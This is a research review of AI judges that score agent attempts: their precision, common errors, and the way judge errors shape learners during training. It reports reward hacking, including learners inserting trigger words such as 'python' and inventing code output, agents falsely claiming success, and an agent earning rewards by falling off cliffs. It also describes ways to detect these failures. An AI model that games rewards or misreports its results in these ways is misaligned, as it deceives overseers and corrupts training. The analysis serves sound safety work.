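Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with more reliable ones, usually from people. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled 1,302 attempts by web agents as successes or failures. When two people labelled the same attempt, they agreed 89% of the time, so a judge that disagrees with a person's labels a tenth of the time may be no worse than a second person. *OSReward* makes its labels more reliable by having three annotators label each attempt and two senior reviewers settle disagreements. Its 1,019 labels took about 800 hours of work.

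A program can check success much more cheaply, but it also makes mistakes, so when it disagrees with a judge, the program may be wrong. In the comparison by Lù and colleagues, the official checking programs of several web benchmarks passed only 56% of the attempts that experts considered successful. One program accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. Programs can also pass attempts that should fail. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), 8.8% of the coding attempts that earned a reward were false positives. An audit found that about half of these contained wrong code, while the others had causes such as faulty extra tests and timeouts.

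The third standard is the true value of a state, meaning how well an ideal agent could do from there. Measuring it requires a simulator and a planner that can solve the task. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4 rate unfinished ALFWorld attempts from 1 to 5, then had a planner that could see everything in the house complete them. The ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the true values, so they account for about 37% of the variation in those values. They are therefore useful for separating promising states from hopeless ones, but not for ranking two similar states.

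In a related test, a small model learned to estimate such values. Its estimates for better agents had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 with the true values when it learned from states that a random agent reached, compared with 0.78 to 0.85 when it learned from a mixture of random and expert play. A feedback model trained on a weak learner's attempts may therefore become less accurate as the learner improves.

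### Why precision matters most for a filter

More attempts can replace a good example that a filter wrongly rejects, but a wrong approval becomes an example to copy. For a filter, *precision*, the share of approvals that are right, therefore matters more than overall accuracy. If a share g of attempts succeed, and the judge approves successes at the rate TPR and failures at the rate FPR, then

precision = g × TPR / (g × TPR + (1 − g) × FPR).

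This is the formula for filtered imitation in one state, written as a proportion instead of odds. An ideal learner that copies the approved actions in that state acts well as often as the judge's approvals are right.

A judge's precision depends partly on the learner. Suppose a judge approves 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and a learner makes 1,000 attempts.

| Successful attempts | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Precision |
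|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The judge is 90% accurate in every row. Its precision falls because there are more failures to approve by mistake and fewer successes to approve correctly. Precision is lowest at the start of training, when a weak learner rarely succeeds.

A stricter judge may score worse in a test but work better as a filter. If it approves 45% of successes and 1% of failures, it is 72% accurate when half of all attempts succeed. But if 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed, it correctly approves 45 and wrongly approves 9, for a precision of 83%. However, the learner needs twice as many attempts to collect the same number of good examples.

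In an extreme case, Lù and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, whether web agents had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, such as buying an extra product. It found 71% of the cases where they had, but only 7% of the cases it flagged were real, presumably because such actions were rare.

### Checking GPT-4 and Llama 2 by hand

Zhong and colleagues measured precision by checking the steps that GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had labelled productive. The table also shows how well the learner performed after training on each model's labels.

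| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's approvals confirmed | 22 of 22 (100%) | 38 of 49 (78%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |
| Llama 2's approvals confirmed | 18 of 56 (32%) | 38 of 79 (48%) | 24 of 62 (39%) |
| Tasks completed, GPT-4 as judge (%) | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| Tasks completed, Llama 2 as judge (%) | 56.0 | 47.0 | 56.5 |

The samples are small, with ten excerpts of up to 20 steps for each model and environment. Even if the steps were independent, 22 correct approvals out of 22 would be compatible with a true precision of about 85%, and steps from the same excerpt are not independent. The researchers also checked only approved steps, so the results don't show how many productive steps each model missed.

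Llama 2's main fault was approving too much. In ALFWorld, it often approved opening and closing cabinets that had nothing to do with the task. In ScienceWorld, it approved going outside to look for aluminium foil when, according to the instruction, the foil was in the kitchen. A larger comparison without human labels fits this pattern. Llama 2 approved 86% and GPT-4 approved 51% of the about 40,000 ALFWorld steps that at least one of them approved.

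Switching to Llama 2 reduced the learner's performance most in ALFWorld, where the gap in precision was widest, and hardly at all in ScienceWorld, where it was narrowest, but three environments are too few to establish a rule. In ScienceWorld, the learner trained on Llama 2's judgements completed slightly more tasks than the cloned policy, which completed 45.8%, although over half of the approvals in the sample were wrong. Low precision is therefore not always harmful, perhaps because some unnecessary steps only take extra time.

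### Judges of web and computer use

Of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested in 2025, the most precise was GPT-4o with a text version of the final web page, which had a precision of 69.8% and recognised 83% of successes. Precision varied between sets of tasks, from 63% on tasks that required understanding images to 95% on basic office tasks.

*OSReward*, from July 2026, tests how well 27 newer and older models judge attempts of up to 100 steps on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. It also has a hard set of 284 attempts, mostly ones the annotators disagreed about. The precision figures below are calculated from the published approval rates and the number of successes in each set.

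| Judge | Successes accepted (%) | Failures caught (%) | Precision (%) | Precision, hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 86 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 79 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 69.0 | 70 | 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 | 46.3 | 59 | 30 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%, just below the 90% that the researchers describe as a common standard for training. It judged the same attempts more accurately than GPT-4o, which shows that better models have made better judges. Models released since July may do better still.

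On the hard set, though, half of Opus 4.8's approvals were wrong. Only 30% of the attempts in this set succeeded, so Qwen3-VL-30B's precision was no better than if it had approved everything. The researchers chose difficult attempts and included more failures, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. But the full set's figures may overstate precision for a weak learner, since 43% of the attempts in that set succeeded. If Opus 4.8 approved successes and failures at the same rates as on the full set, its precision would be about 30% for a learner that succeeds 5% of the time.

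In the same study, the best judges agreed with the checking programs of three other benchmarks almost 90% of the time on phone tasks, about 84% on web tasks and roughly 75% on desktop tasks. Some of the disagreements are probably due to mistakes in the programs.

### The most common mistake

Two-thirds of the judges' errors in *OSReward* were approvals of unfinished tasks, the most common error for every judge. Wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges.

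Lù and colleagues describe a typical case in which a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent puts the right cereal in the cart and stops without buying it, but the judge describes it as purchased. In another case, an agent fails several times to apply a search filter and then writes that it has succeeded, and the judge repeats this claim. A third agent is asked to open an item in the second row of a page. It opens the second item in the first row but describes the item as being in the second row, and the judge, which has no screenshot, accepts this description.

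In the filter and page examples, the judge relied on the agent's account. In the cereal example, the agent said only that it had found the product, so the judge's mistake was to miss part of the instruction. Reliance on the agent's account may also explain why mistakes in reading the screen were harder to catch in *OSReward* than mistakes in planning, which often show in the agent's written reasoning. Judges were also less accurate on long attempts.

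Such errors make an agent look better than it is. Experts found that an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL completed 33% of its tasks on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, but the GPT-4o judge put the figure at 53%. The judge also ranked the Qwen agent above one based on GPT-4o, which the experts had scored 9 points higher.

### What the judge should see

A judge that sees only the final screen can't tell how the agent got there, and the useful part of the earlier record seems to be the text rather than the screenshots. The judges in *OSReward* normally receive the agent's reasoning and actions for every step, plus the last five screenshots. Without the text, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 23% of verdicts changed. The drop in accuracy was several times larger on websites, where typed text often shows what the agent was trying to do. Varying the number of screenshots from 1 to 16 changed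 accuracy by only two or three points, with no clear trend.

Most of the value of the text came from the actions. Leaving out the agent's reasoning but keeping its actions lowered the judges' accuracy by just 1.8 points. On average, then, the reasoning helped the judges slightly, even though agents could use it to mislead them with false claims of success.

The final screen is still worth including. When Lù and colleagues added a screenshot of it to the text history, GPT-4o mini's precision rose from 60.7% to 64.5%. Also adding a text version of the page lowered it to 62.1%. None of these judges could open files or run checks, and being able to do so made a large difference to the selected training data in Hao and colleagues' office tasks.

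A reference solution can help a judge more than extra screenshots. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied correct answers to questions about images where the reasoning was flawed. In one example, a model correctly counts four horses only because it overlooks one and invents another. The table gives the share of these flawed answers that two sizes of Qwen3-VL caught.

| What the judge has for comparison | 32B judge (%) | 235B judge (%) |
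|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 51 |
| The correct final answer | 50 | 55 |
| A full solution | 82 | 82 |

Showing the judges the final answer hardly helped, because all the answers they assessed matched it. When shown a full solution, the smaller judge did as well as the larger one. However, the test favours judges shown the full solution, because a judge that had seen it selected the flawed answers. People confirmed 96% of a sample of 1,000, so the flaws were mostly real, but the test left out any flaws that this judge missed. The table also doesn't show how often each judge rejected sound reasoning.

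The reference for judging an agent could be a demonstration or a list of requirements. Tasks with several good solutions are harder to judge, because the judge might reject a valid solution that differs from the reference.

### Scoring the process as well as the outcome

Without detailed instructions, models are poor at grading how well an agent did a task. In *OSReward*, people rated successful attempts on a two-level scale for how well the actions matched the user's intent. The best judge matched these ratings 59% of the time, averaged across the two levels, where guessing would give 50%. Judges gave almost every attempt the higher rating.

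Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, use a separate *rubric* for each task, a list of behaviours that earn particular scores. Experts wrote rubrics for 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 used them as models to write the rest, which people then reviewed. The same model grades every turn from 0 to 1 on whether it serves the goal (g), avoids waste (e), uses the available information (i) and verifies results (v). The turn's score is

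g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v).

In one task, the agent must find a paper and calculate the volume of a fish bag. On its third turn it opens an irrelevant page and gets 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, for a turn score of 0.3 × 0.22, or 0.066. The final answer is right, but this detour lowers the average score over six turns to 0.66. An attempt passes only if this average is at least 0.60 and a separate outcome score is at least 0.75. The minimum average filtered out 21.2% of passes as lucky.

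On 50 turns that three experts also graded, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the experts' average. The lowest correlation was 0.89, for verification. Agreement was much better than for the quality ratings in *OSReward*, but the tasks and measures differ. Wu and colleagues did not test a judge without rubrics, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the rubrics.

They did test whether process scores select better training data. They trained three Qwen3 models on 5,000 successful attempts, chosen either at random or for their high process scores. The table shows how many of 229 tasks each model passed at least once in three attempts. (The paper doesn't label these numbers as counts, but as percentages they would put the largest model above every frontier model in the study.)

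| Training data | 14B | 30B | 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 44 | 52 |
| Random successful attempts | 34 | 57 | 67 |
| Successful attempts with the best process scores | 44 | 73 | 86 |

Part of the gain may come from learning what the grader rewards, since the test uses the same kind of process score that was used to select the data. But the outcome score also improved, from 0.55 to 0.64 for the largest model, so the learner probably became better at the tasks too.

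### Asking for more than a yes

A yes or no answer doesn't show how confident the model is. If engineers can read the probability the model assigns to "yes", they can make the judge stricter by raising the probability required for approval. The feedback model of Zhong and colleagues in effect uses a threshold of 0.5.

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.8 to filter a robot's attempts at tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard. The judge is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model fine-tuned on real attempts. When it gave a direct yes or no on 40 labelled attempts, it approved 15 successes and 8 failures, a precision of 65%, and rejected 7 successes and 10 failures. The threshold substantially reduced the number of failures approved, though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few attempts. A threshold also tends to reject more successes. Losing some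 successes matters less in *VLAW* because most of the attempts it filters come from a learned simulator, which generates 500 per task in each round, compared with 50 on the real robot.

The wording of the answer also affects accuracy. *TOPReward* (2026), which judges robot videos without extra training, uses the probability of the word "True" because it separated successes from failures better than other words did. The best threshold also varies between models and tasks, so choosing it requires labelled examples. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) sets the threshold high enough to limit wrong approvals while still recognising a chosen share of true matches between behaviour and instruction.

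More reasoning and voting help less. In *OSReward*, more reasoning improved weak judges by a few points but hardly changed the strongest. A majority vote among the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the three tended to make the same mistakes. Asking the same judge the same question again, with some randomness in its answers, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts.

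Agreement between judges is more useful for choosing training data, because disputed attempts can be left out. *OSReward* kept about 85% of a large collection of attempts this way and used them to train a 9-billion-parameter judge, then trained it further by reinforcement learning on failures that looked like successes. On the full benchmark, the share of failures the judge caught rose from 60% to 86%, while the share of successes it accepted fell from 99% to 87%. Its precision rose from 65% to 82%, by the same calculation as before.

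## What happens to the learner when the judge is wrong?

Suppose a judge wrongly approves one failed attempt in ten. It might choose these failures at random, or it might approve exactly those that end with the words "task complete". Both judges get the same score in a test, but a learner can exploit only the second, by writing "task complete" more often. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the attempt really succeeded, and *systematic* if it also depends on what the attempt contains. The rate of systematic errors can therefore rise or fall as the learner changes, while the rate of random errors stays the same throughout training.

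### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse random errors under GRPO. TPR and FPR are again the judge's approval rates, here for successful and failed attempts. After normalisation, the average weight of a successful attempt exceeds that of a failed one by

(TPR − FPR) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. The learner therefore improves as long as TPR is greater than FPR. If the two are equal, the verdicts contain no information, and if TPR is smaller, the learner gets steadily worse. In this idealised model, any positive difference eventually leads to the same result as a perfect judge. It just takes longer, with roughly twice as many training steps for a difference of 0.5. Rad and colleagues also flipped rewards at random while a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to write Python. Its accuracy on new problems rose when the difference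 was positive and fell when it was negative.

Filtered imitation has the same threshold, but the two methods work best with different judges. The lenient judge from the filtering example approves 95% of good attempts and 60% of bad ones, while the strict judge approves 20% and 5%. The strict judge is the better filter because its ratio of TPR to FPR is higher. But if the learner succeeds in 40% of its attempts, the formula gives a gap of 0.80 for the lenient judge and 0.48 for the strict one, so a GRPO learner improves faster with the lenient judge. This is because the lenient judge rejects bad attempts eight times as often as good ones, and GRPO learns from rejected attempts, which filtered imitation ignores.

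Random false negatives matter most late in training, when nearly every attempt succeeds. Most rejections are then mistakes, and they obscure the few real failures. In the model, the failure rate after t steps falls in proportion to 1/t² if the judge approves every success, but only in proportion to 1/t if it wrongly rejects some.

### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, a simple formula makes the reward right on average. Write r for the true result, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and v for the judge's verdict, 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The false-negative rate FNR is 1 − TPR. The judge approves a failure with probability FPR and a success with probability 1 − FNR, so

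E[v | r] = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) r.

Solving for r and putting the actual verdict in place of its expected value gives the corrected reward:

r̂ = (v − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

If the judge approves 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, the denominator is 0.7. An approval is worth 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejection is worth −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. The average reward for a success is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1. For a failure it is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, which is 0 apart from rounding.

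Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, apply this formula to UI-TARS, an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model, receives only the instruction and the final screenshot. They set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to estimate the judge's error rates on each operating system, using attempts with known outcomes. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on a benchmark for each operating system, with OSWorld as the Linux benchmark.

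| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| One model for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| One model for all systems, corrected verdicts | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| A model for each system, raw verdicts | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| A model for each system, corrected verdicts | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

On OSWorld, training with raw verdicts raised the success rate from 28.3% to 41.8%, and training with corrected verdicts raised it only slightly more, to 43.2%. The correction added an average of 5.1 points across the three benchmarks for the models trained on a single system.

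There is no obvious reason for the correction to help. With a single pair of error rates, it subtracts the same number from every verdict and divides by another fixed number. Under GRPO this cancels exactly. If the judge approves 2 of 8 attempts, those 2 get a weight of +1.7 and the others get −0.6, with or without the correction. Sumyk and Kosovan use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares each reward with a second network's prediction rather than a group average. But they acknowledge that there too, shifting and scaling the reward leaves the direction of the update unchanged in expectation.

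The gain may come from the balance between operating systems, since each has its own error rates and therefore its own correction. But that could only matter for the shared model, where the correction added just 1.6 points on average. The gain may also come from larger rewards. The correction divides by a number below 1, which makes the rewards larger and can act like a higher learning rate. Egashira and colleagues interpret an earlier correction of this kind in the same way. The gain could also be due to chance, because Sumyk and Kosovan report no repeated runs. Training on raw verdicts multiplied by the same factor would help separate these explanations.

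The correction would change what a GRPO learner learns if the error rates differed between attempts at the same task. For example, a judge might approve long failed attempts more often than short ones. The formula would then give different values to approvals of long and short attempts, and normalisation would not remove the difference.

### Errors that the learner can trigger

Egashira and colleagues study systematic errors by deliberately adding them to a judge's verdicts. Their learners solve arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. A simple rule then adds errors to the program's verdicts. The learners score about 20% before training, and the table shows their scores on new problems after 500 training steps.

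| Error in the judge | Qwen3, 1.7B (%) | OLMo 3, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Approves half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers with a common formula mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Approves wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Approves every answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
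| Approves every answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mainly slowed the learners down, although OLMo, when trained with random rejections, had not caught up after 500 steps. Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning, because the learner could avoid whatever led to the rejection. The learners did this even when the judge rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then got better at arithmetic. But if the judge rejects every answer to some type of task, the learner cannot avoid the rejections and gets no signal for that type.

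Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the judge accepted answers that were nearly right, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. From then on, nearly every attempt in a group received the same reward, so GRPO had almost no reward differences to learn from and the score stopped rising.

The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. With "Certainly", the learner put the word at the start of its answer and then worked through the problem mostly correctly. It stopped improving because the word already secured the reward. With "python", the learner started to write code and then made up the output. In one example, it wrote a short program for the problem above and gave an invented result of about −33.05, when the right answer is 79.637. The reward reinforced this guessing until the learner could hardly solve any problems.

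### Why the error rate before training was a poor guide

A judge can cause a collapse even if it approves very few wrong answers at the start, because the learner goes on to produce more of them. Egashira and colleagues show this most clearly with the judge that accepts nearly right answers. When they restricted it to accept errors only above the right answer or only below it, it approved strictly fewer wrong answers, but the learners ended up worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors push the learner to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

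The outcome also depends on the learner. A Qwen2.5 model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. But with "Certainly", it levelled off at a much lower score than they did.

The trigger's frequency before training and its *conditional advantage* were more informative. The conditional advantage is the average advantage of answers containing the trigger when an accurate judge supplies the rewards. It is positive if those answers are better than the learner's other answers to the same problems. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern.

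| Trigger | Answers containing it at the start (%) | Conditional advantage | Final success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 2 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 89 |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the learner ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in worse answers, but it was rarer, and the learner learned to solve the problems without it before the false reward could make it common. Phrases that appeared in better answers spread along with those answers, whether they were common or rare at first, and the score then levelled off. Before training, an engineer can measure how common a phrase is and whether it tends to appear in better or worse answers, but only for phrases that someone already suspects of triggering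 the false reward.

Using the accurate checker in one step out of ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it in every second step. The learner usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. Because the flawed judge then approved everything, the learner could learn only from the accurate checker. Making the flaw less reliable also helped. When "python" earned a false approval only half the time, training went almost as well as with a perfect judge. Alternating between judges with different weaknesses might therefore protect a learner, even if none of the judges is accurate.

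### A flawed judge that did little harm

Planted triggers work on every problem, which makes them unusually easy to learn. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studies errors that arose naturally. It compares two groups of learners trained with GRPO on the same 250 Python tasks. One group got its rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about a hundred extra tests per task. The same wrong programs pass the original tests every time, so the errors are systematic.

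After 400 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 learner trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points worse on new tasks than one trained on stricter tests, and a gap of more than 0.75 points is unlikely given the data. The share of false positives among its rewarded programs did not grow during training. Its rewards were still misleading, because it earned 8.4 points more than the learner with the stricter tests without being any better at programming.

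The errors probably did so little harm because there was no general trick to learn. In the largest cluster of wrong programs that passed the original tests, an audit confirmed 55 as wrong, and no two of these were the same. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. In 88% of the groups with at least one approved program, at least one approved program was correct. It got the same reward as any wrong program that passed, so training did not favour the wrong one. The experiment was short and used small models, and a stronger learner might find patterns that these learners missed.

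### Rewards for steps in the wrong order

In robotics and games, a judge often gives rewards throughout the attempt, and false rewards then seem to do more harm than missing ones. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) flipped rewards at random while a robot arm learned to reach a point. The arm still learned when most of its correct rewards were missing, but its performance fell sharply as false rewards became more common.

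This seems to conflict with the formula of Rad and colleagues, in which both kinds of error reduce the same difference. A likely explanation is that the arm is rarely at its goal. If it is at the goal in 1% of steps, a false-positive rate of 10% creates about ten false rewards for every real one, while a false-negative rate of 10% removes only one real reward in ten. The arm can also recover from a missed reward by reaching the goal again, whereas a false reward encourages it to return to the wrong place.

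*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* examines systematic errors of this kind. Its judges are early vision-language models that turn a recording and an instruction each into a list of numbers and reward the agent when the two lists are similar. The agent follows a written walkthrough, one instruction at a time. The table shows results for one of the two judges in *Montezuma's Revenge* (an old video game with keys and locked doors), Minigrid (a set of simple rooms) and Crafter (a survival game). The scores combine the success rates for the separate instructions and are not comparable between games. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for seeing new things and uses no judge.

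| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity score | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity score with the remedy below | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| The same plus a novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The learner did worse in all three games with the plain similarity score than with no extra reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it collected rewards for falling off cliffs. A good test result did not prevent such problems. In Crafter, 98% of the judge's approvals on test recordings were right, but the learner often behaved in ways unlike anything in those recordings.

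One cause is that the similarity score depends much more on what appears in a recording than on the order in which it appears. If the instruction is to turn off a machine and then repair it, an agent that repairs the machine while it is running and then turns it off gets nearly the same score as one that follows the instruction. An agent that only turns the machine off can also score highly.

To measure the effect of order alone, the researchers replaced the judge with rewards calculated from the game's internal data. The agent had to leave a part of *Montezuma's Revenge* through a locked door, and it always received a novelty bonus.

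| Rewards for following the instructions | Reached the exit (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Correct, and only in the right order | 100 |
| Correct, plus small rewards near each target | 73.3 |
| For each instruction, in any order | 16.7 |

When the agent could earn rewards for instructions in any order, it kept walking to the door, the last instruction, without fetching the key. Completing every instruction would still have earned the most, but the agent stayed with the easy reward it had found. Leaving out the instruction rewards was much safer, since the agent reached the exit every time with the novelty bonus alone.

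The proposed remedy pays the agent only once for each instruction, when the similarity score passes a high threshold, and pays less if this happens often:

reward = max(1 − p, 0),

where p is the share of steps in the previous round at which the score passed the threshold for that instruction. If it passed in 30% of steps, the reward is 0.7. Motif's division by the number of repeats has a similar purpose. The remedy tripled the score in Minigrid and helped a little in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Crafter it made things worse, because the player has to drink again and again to survive and the discount penalises this repetition.

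Even with the remedy, the judge's value is doubtful in two of the three games. The best combination did barely better than the novelty bonus alone in Minigrid, and far worse in Crafter. Some of the loss in Crafter was due to the walkthrough, which was also a poor guide. For instance, it had no instructions for handling a zombie attack.

Current judges can read a full list of actions, so they should detect the wrong order more often than a similarity score does. But their most common mistake is still approving unfinished tasks, which gives the learner the same incentive to stop halfway.

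### Right verdicts on badly run attempts

A judge can be right about every outcome and still approve behaviour that the learner should not copy. For example, Lauffer and colleagues filtered successful but repetitive attempts out of their expert corrections. Some of the training tasks were easy enough to solve despite the repetition.

The repetition filter caught only 3.6% of the attempts in the 32B learner's data, 43 for repeated reading and 2 for identical actions. Keeping those attempts in the data reduced the share of SWE-bench Verified issues the learner solved from 40.0% to 36.4%. This drop of 18 issues out of 500 is smaller than the 7B learner's, from 17% to 11%, and part of it could be chance.

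Lauffer and colleagues argue that long runs of nearly identical actions dominate the training update and reinforce the habit of repeating them. This fits the 7B learner, whose expert was an open model of a kind that tends to get stuck in loops. It fits the 32B learner less well, because that learner trained only on the turns of its expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Any loop that ended before the expert took over was in the history but was not a training target. When GPT-5 classified the failures, the 32B learner trained without the filter did not seem to loop more than the one trained with it. It less often failed to submit a patch (13.6% against 18.1%), and loops accounted for about half of these cases for both learners. Its lower score came from patches that did not work, and it is unclear how the repetitive attempts caused them.

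The same problem could affect reinforcement learning, where every action in a successful attempt gets a positive weight. A short program can easily catch repetition, but catching other bad habits, such as skipping tests or guessing when a file is missing, requires a judge that looks at the steps as well as the result.

### Checks during training

The most useful check is to compare the judge's verdicts with those of a more reliable judge, such as a person or a thorough set of tests, on a small sample of the learner's attempts. With 100 successes and 100 failures, an engineer can estimate the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR) to within about 0.1. The sample has to come from the current learner, because the judge's systematic errors change as the learner changes.

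Some warning signs need no new labels. If the judge had 10% false positives and 20% false negatives before training, and those rates still hold, it cannot approve more than about 80% of attempts, even if every attempt succeeds. An approval rate of 95% means that the learner has found a kind of attempt that the judge wrongly approves, or at least that the judge's error rates have changed. Below that ceiling, the correction formula turns the approval rate into an expected success rate. If the judge approves 66% of attempts, the learner's success rate should be (0.66 − 0.10)/0.7, or 80%. If a labelled sample shows a success rate of 50%, the old error rates no longer apply.

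The table lists a sign for each of the failures above. "True success" means success according to the more reliable check.

| Failure | Sign during training |
|---|---|
| Verdicts are no better than chance | The judge approves failures about as often as successes |
| False negatives cause a delay | The learner's format or language changes suddenly, and true success rises late |
| False negatives block a type of task | The judge approves no attempts at that type, including correct ones |
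| False positives cause a plateau | Most groups get identical approvals, and true success stops rising |
| False positives cause a collapse | Approvals rise while true success falls |
| The judge ignores order or missing steps | It still approves recordings after someone swaps their steps or cuts off the end |
| The learner succeeds by bad conduct | Approved attempts get longer or contain more repeated actions |

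To find an unknown trigger, an engineer can look for phrases and actions that have become much more common in approved attempts since training began, then estimate the conditional advantage of each from labelled attempts. The most urgent pattern to fix is one that is spreading even though it goes with worse results, because the "python" run began with such a pattern.

An audit before training can show where labels are most needed. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and each program was run on both sets of tests. The share of approved programs that failed the stricter tests predicted where false positives would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks the audit flagged, 46% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the others. The audit covers only what the untrained model does, so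 it can miss a trigger that is rare at first. Repeating the audit with the current learner every few hundred steps would catch such a trigger once it starts to appear more often.
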